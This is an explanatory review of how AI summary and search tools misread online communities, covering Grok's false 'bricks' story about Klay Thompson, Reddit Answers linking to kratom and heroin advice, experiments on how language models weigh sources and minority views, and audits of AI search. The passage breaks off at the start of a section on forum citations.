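In early April 2024, the social network X began testing news summaries by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Quartz, the summaries replaced the trending section for paying users, and Grok based them on the latest posts. On 16 April, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in the Golden State Warriors' loss to the Sacramento Kings, which eliminated the Warriors from playoff contention. Grok then generated a story saying Thompson had been accused of vandalizing houses in Sacramento with bricks. It was the fifth-highest trending story when Engadget's *X’s AI bot is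 so dumb it can’t tell the difference* covered it.

Basketball fans call a badly missed shot a brick. Engadget and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) both concluded that Grok had taken the slang literally. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024) gives a fuller explanation. After the game, many users pasted the same mock statement from a shaken homeowner, and its details closely match Grok's story.

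| The joke that fans pasted | Grok's story |
|---|---|
| The writer is OK | Nobody reported injuries |
| Bricks have damaged the writer's house | Bricks have damaged several houses |
| The writer's window is gone | Bricks have shattered windows |
| The writer's hands were shaking | The incidents have shaken the community |
| The writer called the sheriff | Authorities are investigating |
| The writer told police it was Klay Thompson | Thompson faces accusations |

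The Decoder lists the broken windows and the investigation among the details that Grok made up, but both have counterparts in the joke. X doesn't appear to have explained the error, so we can only infer that Grok's story came from the joke, though the table strongly supports that inference. A dictionary of basketball slang alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the joke does describe bricks hitting a house.

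Fans knew that Thompson had missed every shot and that the posts were copypasta, text that people copy and repost for fun. Grok's story attributed reports of damage to "several individuals", perhaps because the system had counted copies of one joke as separate witnesses. Since the posts all came from the same text, more of them should not have made the story any more believable.

X told readers in small print to verify Grok's output. Engadget reported that fans responded with posts that sarcastically confirmed the story. A person or program that checked the story by searching X would have found more posts that appeared to come from witnesses.

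### Kratom beside a family medicine forum

In October 2025, a healthcare worker noticed a link to Reddit Answers below their post on r/FamilyMedicine. The linked answer was titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The worker said the first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom; this account appears in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025). Kratom is a herbal extract that is illegal in some US states, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns that it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

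The heroin advice came after the worker asked Reddit Answers about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned of addiction and linked to crisis services, but another led to a post by someone who said that heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that the tool also gave potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborns, alongside some correct steps.

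The glue and brick cases involved misread jokes, but the people who praised kratom and heroin may have been sincere, and such posts may be normal on a forum where patients swap experiences. Better sarcasm detection would therefore not have helped. The trouble came from placing one person's testimony beside a medical forum with different standards. The worker feared that readers would think r/FamilyMedicine had endorsed the advice. Regulars knew it hadn't, but nothing in the link seems to have made that clear to visitors.

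The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine couldn't turn off Reddit Answers, so they instead posted a notice at the top of the page urging members to disregard its answers. Moderators of other health forums complained that they couldn't flag dangerous answers.

Reddit told 404 Media that it had changed the tool so that "Related Answers" on sensitive topics would no longer appear on conversation pages. It also said that Reddit Answers excluded private, quarantined and adult communities and some mature topics. Engadget asked which topics the change covered but had received no reply when it published. The change probably dealt with the most misleading part of the problem, since a reader who goes to Reddit Answers directly is less likely to think the answer came from r/FamilyMedicine. But Reddit still decided which topics were sensitive instead of letting the moderators decide.

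Reddit has given moderators more choice over another AI tool, Rules Hub, which judges whether posts break the "intent" of a subreddit's rules. Moderators decide whether it flags suspected violations or removes them. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). So Reddit can already give a model a community's rules, and could in principle do the same for summaries. That would help with written norms, but not with the unwritten ones that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found.

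AI summaries are spreading across Reddit. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements, shows that in 2026 Reddit began testing summaries of trending topics and of conversations about products, as well as an "Ask" tab in search. The announcements from May to November describe moderator settings for images, links and video comments, but don't mention a way to keep a community out of Reddit Answers. Reddit may have announced one elsewhere.

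### How often this happens

Some evidence that summaries lose norms comes from a single complaint. In *Summaries AI Beta Spoilers*, a user of the chat platform Discord described a thread where people had hidden spoilers so that nobody would learn a plot twist by accident. Discord's experimental summary showed the hidden text. The post had no replies, and it doesn't show whether other summaries did the same.

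Even the famous cases can't show how often AI tools misread a community, because people share answers that are funny or alarming, and nobody counts the jokes a tool handled correctly. Some of the evidence is also false. Google said that a very large number of faked screenshots, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, circulated alongside the real errors in May 2024.

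Google found content-policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure counts only answers that are harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, so it leaves out misreadings that were merely wrong. Error rates have to come from audits that choose their questions in advance.

Viral cases probably also give a distorted picture of what the errors look like. The advice to put glue on pizza went viral because almost everyone could see it was wrong. If a tool repeated a joke about tax deadlines or houseplants as fact and the result sounded reasonable, readers would have no reason to take a screenshot.

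## Do language models weigh sources when they can see them?

Including usernames, flair and scores in a summary tool's prompt changes the summary only if the language model uses them. Researchers test this by giving models conflicting claims and varying the source details in the prompt. The details usually affect the answer, but often in ways that have little to do with how reliable a source is.

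### Relevance before credibility

In an early experiment limited to the text of the sources, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", told it to use only those passages, and recorded which side it took. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

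For most of the models, passages with wording close to the question won more often. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone did not help and sometimes hurt. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate considerably. In the invented heater thread, "Running a heater from an extension cord works fine" should therefore beat "That is how my garage burned", which shares hardly any words with the question.

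Wan and colleagues did not show the models web addresses or dates, so their results concern how a passage reads, not who wrote it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also old now.

### Invented newspapers and invented users

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source itself. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pairs of tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables in each pair differed in one detail. For example, Sarah Kim's birth date was October 1986 in one table and August 1987 in the other. There were 7,440 pairs, and because everything in them was fictional, the models could not already know the answer.

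The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users with names in the style of Reddit's automatic suggestions. The researchers first asked each question without sources, then attributed table A to one source and table B to another. They measured the source preference, or SP, as

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources}),$$

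where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. The SP is then 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. The researchers averaged this over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, because many models lean towards whichever table comes first or second.

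All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

All the models also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. A forum score is another sign of popularity and might have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

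They then paired a government agency's version with a conflicting one from social media users and added support for the users' version in three ways. The table shows how much each changed the average SP.

| Extra support for the users' version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A second user's name on the same table | 6.17 points |
| A second copy of the table, from a different user | 33.90 points |
| A second copy of the table, from the same user | 30.04 points |

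Adding a second source had little effect unless the text also appeared twice. Repeating the text from the same source had almost as much effect as repeating it from a different one. Either kind of repetition reversed the ranking, so that every model favoured the social media version over the government's. This differs from human herding, because a second copy from the same user doesn't add another person's opinion. It may help explain Grok's story about bricks, in which Grok seems to have treated many copies of one joke as separate reports.

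An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the problem, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer to a prompt with a repeated table as the original model gave when the table appeared once. The training minimized

$$L = 0.2\,D(\text{original, once} \parallel \text{copy, once}) + 0.8\,D(\text{original, once} \parallel \text{copy, repeated}),$$

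where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary behaviour close to the original's, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The training used only newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. With an added instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when the model chose between a table from a government source and an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. This is a good result, but it comes from one small model choosing between tidy tables.

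The fix also preserves whatever ranking of sources a model already has, and that ranking can be wrong. Schuster and colleagues point out that a fixed preference for newspapers over individuals would rank *Pravda* above Oppenheimer on atomic submarines. That preference would not help much within a forum, where nearly all the sources are individuals. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and a model that reasons might behave differently.

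### Knowing a track record and using it

A source's past accuracy is better evidence than its type. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios to see whether the models use past accuracy. In one kind of scenario, two observers disagree about a simple fact, such as whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The prompt shows that one observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight.

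Being right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than tossing a coin. If nothing else distinguished the two reports, the odds would therefore favour the first observer's answer by seven to one. The scenarios contain other evidence too, so Zhang and colleagues did not mark either answer as correct. They swapped the two track records, left everything else alone, and measured how much the model's choices changed:

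$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{B's observer has the better record}) - P(B \mid \text{A's observer has the better record}).$$

Here P(B) is the share of scenarios in which the model chose answer B. A model that always sided with the observer who had the better record would score 100 points, and one that ignored the records would score 0. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model which observer had the better record.

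They measured the effect of independence similarly, by varying whether the reports came from separate original records or the same one. The main test varied this together with track records and evidence quality. A narrower test always had two speakers and varied only whether they passed on one record or two. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

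| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping track records | Independence, main test | Independence, two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

All five models could identify which observer had the better record, but they differed greatly in how much the record affected their answers. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time the records were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B's choices never changed.

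GPT-5.4 shows nearly the reverse pattern to GPT-6 Sol, responding weakly to track records and strongly to independence. GPT-6 Sol can still use independence, since its choices moved 42.3 points in the two-speaker test. Its figure in the main test was only 0.7, probably because its choices there followed the track records almost completely, which left independence little room to matter.

Repetition had less effect here than in the experiments with tables. For an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same record added 5.7. Replacing the shared record with a separate one added 58.7. One likely reason is that the prompts stated which original record each message came from. Forum comments rarely state their source, so a model would have to infer that five posts repeat one rumour.

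The order of the reports in the prompt also affected some models' choices, although order is not evidence of who is right. It shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. The order in which a summary tool's search step lists comments could therefore affect the tool's answer.

### Instructions that changed the answers

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models use the track records by adding text to the prompt, without adding new evidence. The table shows the effect, in points, of swapping the records under each version of the prompt, over all 500 scenarios.

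| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The facts about the sources, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| The same facts, arranged by source | 25.2 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| The arranged facts and a rule for weighing them | 64.4 | 65.0 | 0.6 |

The rule, which did not hint at an answer, was that the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether the reports were independent and when the events happened. The model should not treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support or let the order of the reports in the text decide its answer.

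Tidier formatting made little difference to how the two larger models used track records. Restating the facts helped, and the rule helped much more. If this carries over to forums, telling a model how much flair should count may achieve more than adding flair as another data field. The smallest model still didn't use the track records when given the rule, but the rule raised its response to independence in the two-speaker test from 36.2 points to 58.2.

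These scenarios had no correct answer, so the larger effects show only that a prompt can change which evidence a model uses, not that it makes the model more accurate. In other scenarios, a trusted record settled the question, and all three models answered every one correctly with every version of the prompt.

### Labels that overturn correct answers

Models can also give a source too much weight. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a note that gave a wrong answer and began "According to the verified source". The prompt didn't identify the source or show that anyone had verified it.

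In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok 4.20) of the answers that had been correct without it. In Gemini 3.1 Pro it flipped only 0.6%, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. In the five open-weight models, the "verified" wording had the most effect and a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had the least.

The source of the claim mattered as well as how confidently it was stated. GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers rose by 34.5 points when the verified source gave the wrong answer, but fell by 3.1 points when a user claiming to be a domain expert gave the same answer. AI companies train models not to agree with users just to please them, but this evidently does not guarantee that models will resist wrong answers from other sources.

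Kumar and Chopra found further evidence of this inside three open-weight models, where they identified one pattern of internal activity associated with source notes and another with users' claims. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by about 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern cut it by 11 at most. A related method lowered Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the model could still learn from a correct source, which a summary tool would need to do.

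Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, compared the effects of several source labels on answers to multiple-choice exam questions, using 220,000 outputs from four models in five languages. Models that had first answered correctly switched to a particular wrong option 41.1% of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen it, and 12.5% of the time when told that most people had. On a forum, flair resembles the expert label and a score resembles the majority label, so flair might influence models more than scores do.

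The preference for experts appears in other tasks too. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models other people's and other models' answers to questions on reading, reasoning and morals. The models conformed more to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to answers labelled as coming from friends or other language models, even when the experts were wrong.

However, following an expert is often sensible. The models in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment got only about half of the questions right without help, and they had no indication that the expert was wrong. When the expert had chosen the correct option, the models' accuracy rose to 84.9%. Deferring to experts does more harm than good only if they are wrong often enough, and the experiment doesn't measure how often real experts are wrong.

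A fairer test is whether models defer less to less accurate sources. The researchers also attributed the wrong option to a source that was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to that option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
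| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude followed the source much more often when told it was reliable. GPT-5.4 seldom followed it. Qwen followed it about a quarter of the time even when told it was usually wrong. The models answered without extended reasoning, and some of the lowest rates may only reflect models switching answers by chance.

### A thread with an impossible statistic

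The experiment closest to a forum thread is Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, which used invented workplace message threads. In one, most of four sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst says 49%. The model has to give its own estimate. The researchers measured its reliance on the dissenter as

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{average of the others}}{\text{dissenter's figure} - \text{average of the others}}.$$

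An estimate of 82% gives a reliance of 0, one of 49% gives 1, and one of 60% gives about 0.67.

The analyst's claim had almost no influence on its own. A plausible description of the method added a great deal, which is reasonable, and statistics added more. In some versions, though, the analyst reported an impossible statistic, a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03% from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two points on either side. Across six models and three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

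Claude Opus 4.5 identified this error every time when the researchers showed it the claim alone and asked for a statistical review. When the claim appeared in the thread, it questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 15.4% of cases, and it still endorsed the analyst in about two-thirds of those. Some errors were too hard for Opus even in isolation, such as an impossible figure in a marketing example, which it identified only 15% of the time.

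The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. Opus's reliance on the dissenter fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but it also fell from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. Their conclusion seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Even so, people building a real tool would not know in advance which errors to list.

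### Ignoring a cue and obeying one

Supplying the missing cues would therefore not be enough, because models can ignore an informative cue, such as a track record, or rely on one that carries almost no information, such as the word "verified".

GPT-5.4 barely changed its choices when two sources' track records were swapped, or when it was told that a source was right 90% of the time instead of 20%. But an unexplained note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of its correct answers. The prompts differed between these experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the model responded more to a claim of authority than to evidence of accuracy.

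The two failures need different remedies. Telling the model to give more weight to sources might lead it to favour the electrician in the heater thread, but also a seller with "MD" in their username. Telling it to be sceptical might protect readers from the seller but lose the electrician's warning. A tool would do better to tell the model what each label means on that forum, for example whether moderators asked for proof, though none of these experiments tested this approach.

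None of these studies used real forum threads either. Their sources were invented or unnamed, most made one clear claim, and none made jokes. Real comments are messier, and their cues can conflict, as when an unlabelled user with 300 points contradicts a physician with 4.

Two other studies use real Reddit comments but answer different questions. *VASTU* (2026) asks models to predict whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes. In some versions, the models also see a description of the community and the preceding comment. According to the paper's subtitle, models struggle to recognize what communities value. Because the models have to guess the votes, the study doesn't test whether they would use votes they could see.

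Goyal and colleagues checked whether Reddit Answers favours high-scoring comments only because they answer the question more directly. They repeated the analysis with top-level comments alone and estimated how much an unmeasured factor such as relevance could change the result. Comments with higher scores were still more likely to be selected, but this cannot show whether scores affect how the model weighs the selected comments when it writes the answer.

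## What happens to disagreement and minority views?

A summary of one document only has to report its contents accurately, but a summary of many people's opinions also has to be right about how many people hold each one. The invented heater summary, for example, stated that users "mostly favour" the extension cord. Even a plain "users say" implies that a view is common, although the tool may have found it in two comments and never counted the rest.

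Words for quantities are also vague. *VAQUUM* (2025) asked 203 English speakers to rate the accuracy of picture captions such as "There are a lot of apples in the image". Ratings for "many" tended to rise with the number of objects, but the correlation was only 0.38 (1 would be a perfect match). Ratings for "some" tended to fall as the number rose, with a weaker correlation of −0.20. Readers told that "some users" had a problem therefore learn little about how many did.

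It is also unclear whether "most users" means most of the comments the tool retrieved, most of those in the thread, or most members of the forum. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), researchers who tried AI tools for analysing forums doubted that anonymous commenters were representative and wanted to check summaries against the original comments.

### Counting the support for each statement

One way to check a summary is to match each statement in it to the comments that support it. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, does this for product reviews. If there are *m* reviews, the support for a statement *y* is

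$$\text{support}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}C(x_i,y),$$

where *C* is 1 if review *x<sub>i</sub>* implies the statement and 0 if it doesn't. A summary's score is the average over its sentences. Sentences earn nothing if they repeat an earlier one or state something trivial, such as "It is a shoe".

Suppose 20 people review a kettle, and a tool writes: "Users say it boils quickly. Many report that it is noisy, though some disagree." The reviews, the summary and the counts below are invented.

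| View | Wording in the summary | Reviews that support it | Real share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It boils quickly | "Users say" | 14 of 20 | 70% | Fair |
| It is noisy | "Many report" | 3 of 20 | 15% | Overstated |
| It is quiet | "Some disagree" | 5 of 20 | 25% | Understated |
| The lid can come off while pouring | Missing | 2 of 20 | 10% | Left out |

The summary makes the complaint about noise look like the main view, but more reviewers found the kettle quiet. Only eight of the 20 reviews mention noise, and three of those call the kettle noisy. The word "many" is easier to defend if it refers only to those eight, but readers can't tell that from the summary.

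The three statements average 37% support. Adding the warning about the lid would lower the average to 30%, although the warning may be the most useful thing in the reviews. A summary can therefore get high support by reporting common views and leaving out every rare one. Malon's score also doesn't check whether "many" was the right word. The extra step in the table does this by comparing the wording with the count.

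Malon tested the method on sets of eight Amazon reviews. Summaries written by people scored 0.22 to 0.24, only a little above the 0.18 to 0.19 for sentences picked at random. A program that chose sentences based on their support scored 0.47. People who write summaries evidently either don't just pick the most common opinions or can't keep count of them. The scores are approximate because the software that judged support had a balanced accuracy of about 80% against human judgments.

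### Whose views lose out

The most direct evidence on minority opinions comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of 18 models. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Models summarized each set of 1,000 opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

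Opinions whose writers saw themselves as a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that software identified as having unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race, scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

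The gaps are small, but they aren't trivial, because the best and worst models' overall scores were only 0.07 apart. Their size is uncertain because the program's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. Some opinions that their writers called minority views were vague rather than rare. One writer wanted more data on tariffs, as many others might have.

Models don't always favour the larger side. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news. Most gave too much coverage to negative Amazon reviews. All 13 favoured left-leaning tweets, while most favoured right-leaning news articles.

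The two tendencies can combine. In a closer analysis of six models, all six gave positive reviews too little coverage when most reviews of a product were negative. Five of them treated a negative minority better than a positive one. An unhappy minority may therefore have a better chance of appearing in a product summary than a happy one. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer or larger ones aren't necessarily fairer. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) compared 13 models on political news and found that medium-sized ones often did best.

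These results depend on what counts as fair. Under proportional representation, if two-thirds of reviews are positive, two-thirds of the summary's content should be too. Li and colleagues prefer equal coverage, which they measure as

$$EC=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p-p_k|.$$

Here *p* is the chance that a random summary sentence covers a random review, *p<sub>k</sub>* is that chance for a random review in group *k*, and *K* is the number of groups. A score of 0 is perfectly fair.

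Equal coverage and proportional representation give different results when reviewers on one side mostly make the same points. If most of the positive reviews praise the same two features, two sentences can cover nearly all of them, while a smaller group with four different complaints needs four sentences. In 25 cases where the standards gave different results for a summary, human judgments were closer to equal coverage in 17 and to proportional representation in eight.

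### Losing a speaker in the middle

A summary can also omit a view because of where it appears in the text. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches.

Cunningham and colleagues needed a new test because common ones are barely sensitive to who said what. In a toy debate about buying doughnuts, a standard measure gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent, but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. The new test uses a model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compares the result with the original speech. It gave the paraphrase 0.56 and the swapped version 0.50.

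Most models less accurately represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma3, left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this problem. Summarizing each speech separately, under headings such as position and argument, and then combining the results did help, but speakers from left-of-centre parties still tended to be represented more accurately than others.

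In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many of the reviews were positive or negative, then write a summary that matched those proportions. In one set of tests, this cut the share of unfair summaries from 55.2% to 51.4% for GPT-4o-mini when it also reasoned step by step. With a plain prompt, it raised the share from 57.2% to 62.2% for the much smaller Llama 3-8B, perhaps because that model counted badly.

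In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separate combining critics' differing views from writing the summary. Their system records what each film critic thought of aspects such as the plot and the acting. It then finds the overall verdict that disagrees least with the critics as a group, and a language model only puts that verdict into words. With this method, weaker models performed about as well as stronger ones.

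This makes summaries more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily protect minority views. Suppose 12 critics like a film's pacing and eight dislike it. If the system picks the verdict that the fewest critics disagree with, it will choose "good", which conflicts with eight critics, over "bad", which conflicts with 12. The minority view stays in the summary only if the system also passes on how divided the critics were.

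### What key points keep from r/ChangeMyView

Some tools reduce a debate to key points, which are short statements of each side's main arguments. For *ARGCMV*, Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025) used OpenAI models to extract key points from 12,262 arguments on r/ChangeMyView.

Unlike an ordinary summary, this format separates the two sides and links every key point to the comments that make it. A reader could count those comments instead of guessing what "many" means. Each argument had 2.8 key points on average.

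The dataset leaves out branches with more than two participants, so it can't show how a larger group divided. It also replaces usernames with random strings. It counts everything the original poster writes as an argument for the opening opinion and everything the other person writes as an argument against it. The forum exists to change posters' minds, but if a poster gives up the opinion halfway through, their later comments still count in its favour. Similarly, if the other person agrees with half of the opinion, all their comments still count against it.

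Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments to see whether the model had missed at least one key point. One found that it had in 15.7% of them and the other in 17.1%, though they often disagreed about which arguments were affected. The omissions were mostly in long arguments that made many points. Someone with an unusual and complicated view may be more likely to have a point left out than someone who repeats a familiar view.

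The same figures also support using AI summaries. The model caught every key point in roughly five out of six arguments. Few people would read far enough into a thread of a thousand comments to find a good objection near the bottom, but a model that received the whole thread could find it and put it in the first paragraph. However, Reddit Answers mostly selects high-scoring comments, so its model may never receive an objection that scored low.

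### Group statements that gave dissenters more weight

The best evidence that AI can represent minority views fairly comes from an experiment on political discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants in small groups, usually of five, wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

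One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, criticized the winner in writing, and received revised versions.

The researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between the two sides, to see whose views the statements reflected. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but outside judges saw no difference in whether the two included the minority view.

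Giving minority views extra weight in the text didn't stop minorities from shrinking. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority side. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the minority's influence is only an average across the experiments, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports another criticism, from Volpe, that making agreement the goal may conflict with deliberation itself.

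The experiment is also quite unlike a forum summary. Every member's opinion went into the system, and the minority gained its extra weight only after people had a chance to object, whereas Reddit commenters never see a draft of the answer that uses their words.

How a system treats minority views is partly a design choice. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that designers can count everyone equally, consider only the most dissatisfied member, or avoid producing a single statement. Pol.is, which *Habermolt* (2026) describes, asks people to vote on short statements and groups the voters by their answers, producing a map of the disagreement.

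### Headcount, votes and arguments

A balanced summary could divide space among views by how many people hold them, how many votes they received, or how well people argued for them. The right choice depends on the question the summary is meant to answer.

| Basis for weighting | A question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Do owners like this kettle? | Campaigns can flood the discussion, and many owners never post |
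| Votes | Which answer does this forum support? | Early votes and visibility affect the score |
| Quality of argument | Can the lid come off while pouring? | Someone has to judge the arguments |

If two owners give detailed reports of the same fault with a product's lid, the lid is worth checking, even if 18 others had no trouble. But one argument for a new forum rule, however good, doesn't show that members want it.

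US government agencies have a formal process that gives arguments priority over the number of people making them. Before they adopt a regulation, they invite the public to send "data, views, or arguments", and courts expect them to respond to significant comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments. About 25 million came from a single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, and many of those were copies of text that campaigners had distributed. Counting every copy would favour the largest campaign, so the researchers grouped near-identical comments and analysed one from each group.

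Individual arguments can affect a rule. Of the comments that the researchers matched to a rule's new provisions, 26% had their wording taken directly into the rule.

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, so it matters how well models judge arguments. When Spangher and colleagues asked models for their own feedback on proposed rules, the feedback overlapped with up to 68% of the claims from government commenters but as little as 26% of those from labour unions. The researchers did not test how models rate other people's arguments. If models show the same leanings when they do, a summary that ranks comments by quality could rank the unions' arguments lower for reasons unrelated to their strength.

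## What do audits of AI search find?

Researchers audit AI search by putting thousands of questions to public tools and comparing the answers with the pages they cite. These audits found that Google's AI Overviews cite forums much less often than ordinary Google results link to them, and that the cited pages support most of the claims in the overviews. Researchers know much less about claims that come from forum comments, partly because the largest check of AI Overviews excluded Reddit and other social platforms.

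### From a question to a verdict

Auditors submit a set of questions to the tool automatically, save each answer with its links, and download the cited pages. Then they split each answer into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, a sentence tells readers to call their provider because a charge may be reversible and other users have disputed it successfully. That sentence makes three claims, and the cited comments might support only one. A language model then compares each claim with the cited text. In the more careful audits, people check a sample of the results.

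How often an audit finds AI overviews depends strongly on the searches it uses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in March and April 2026, roughly half of them about sports. Only 13.7% produced an overview, though the rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 11,500 queries ranging from product searches to debate topics, and 65.6% produced an overview.

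Answers also vary by chance. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time. For each query, they divided the number of source pages that appeared in both runs by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. In Goyal and colleagues' audit of Reddit Answers, two runs of the same question retrieved identical sources 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6% for questions from small ones. An audit that asks each question once can still give good averages, but it can't show what a particular person would have seen.

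### How often AI search cites forums

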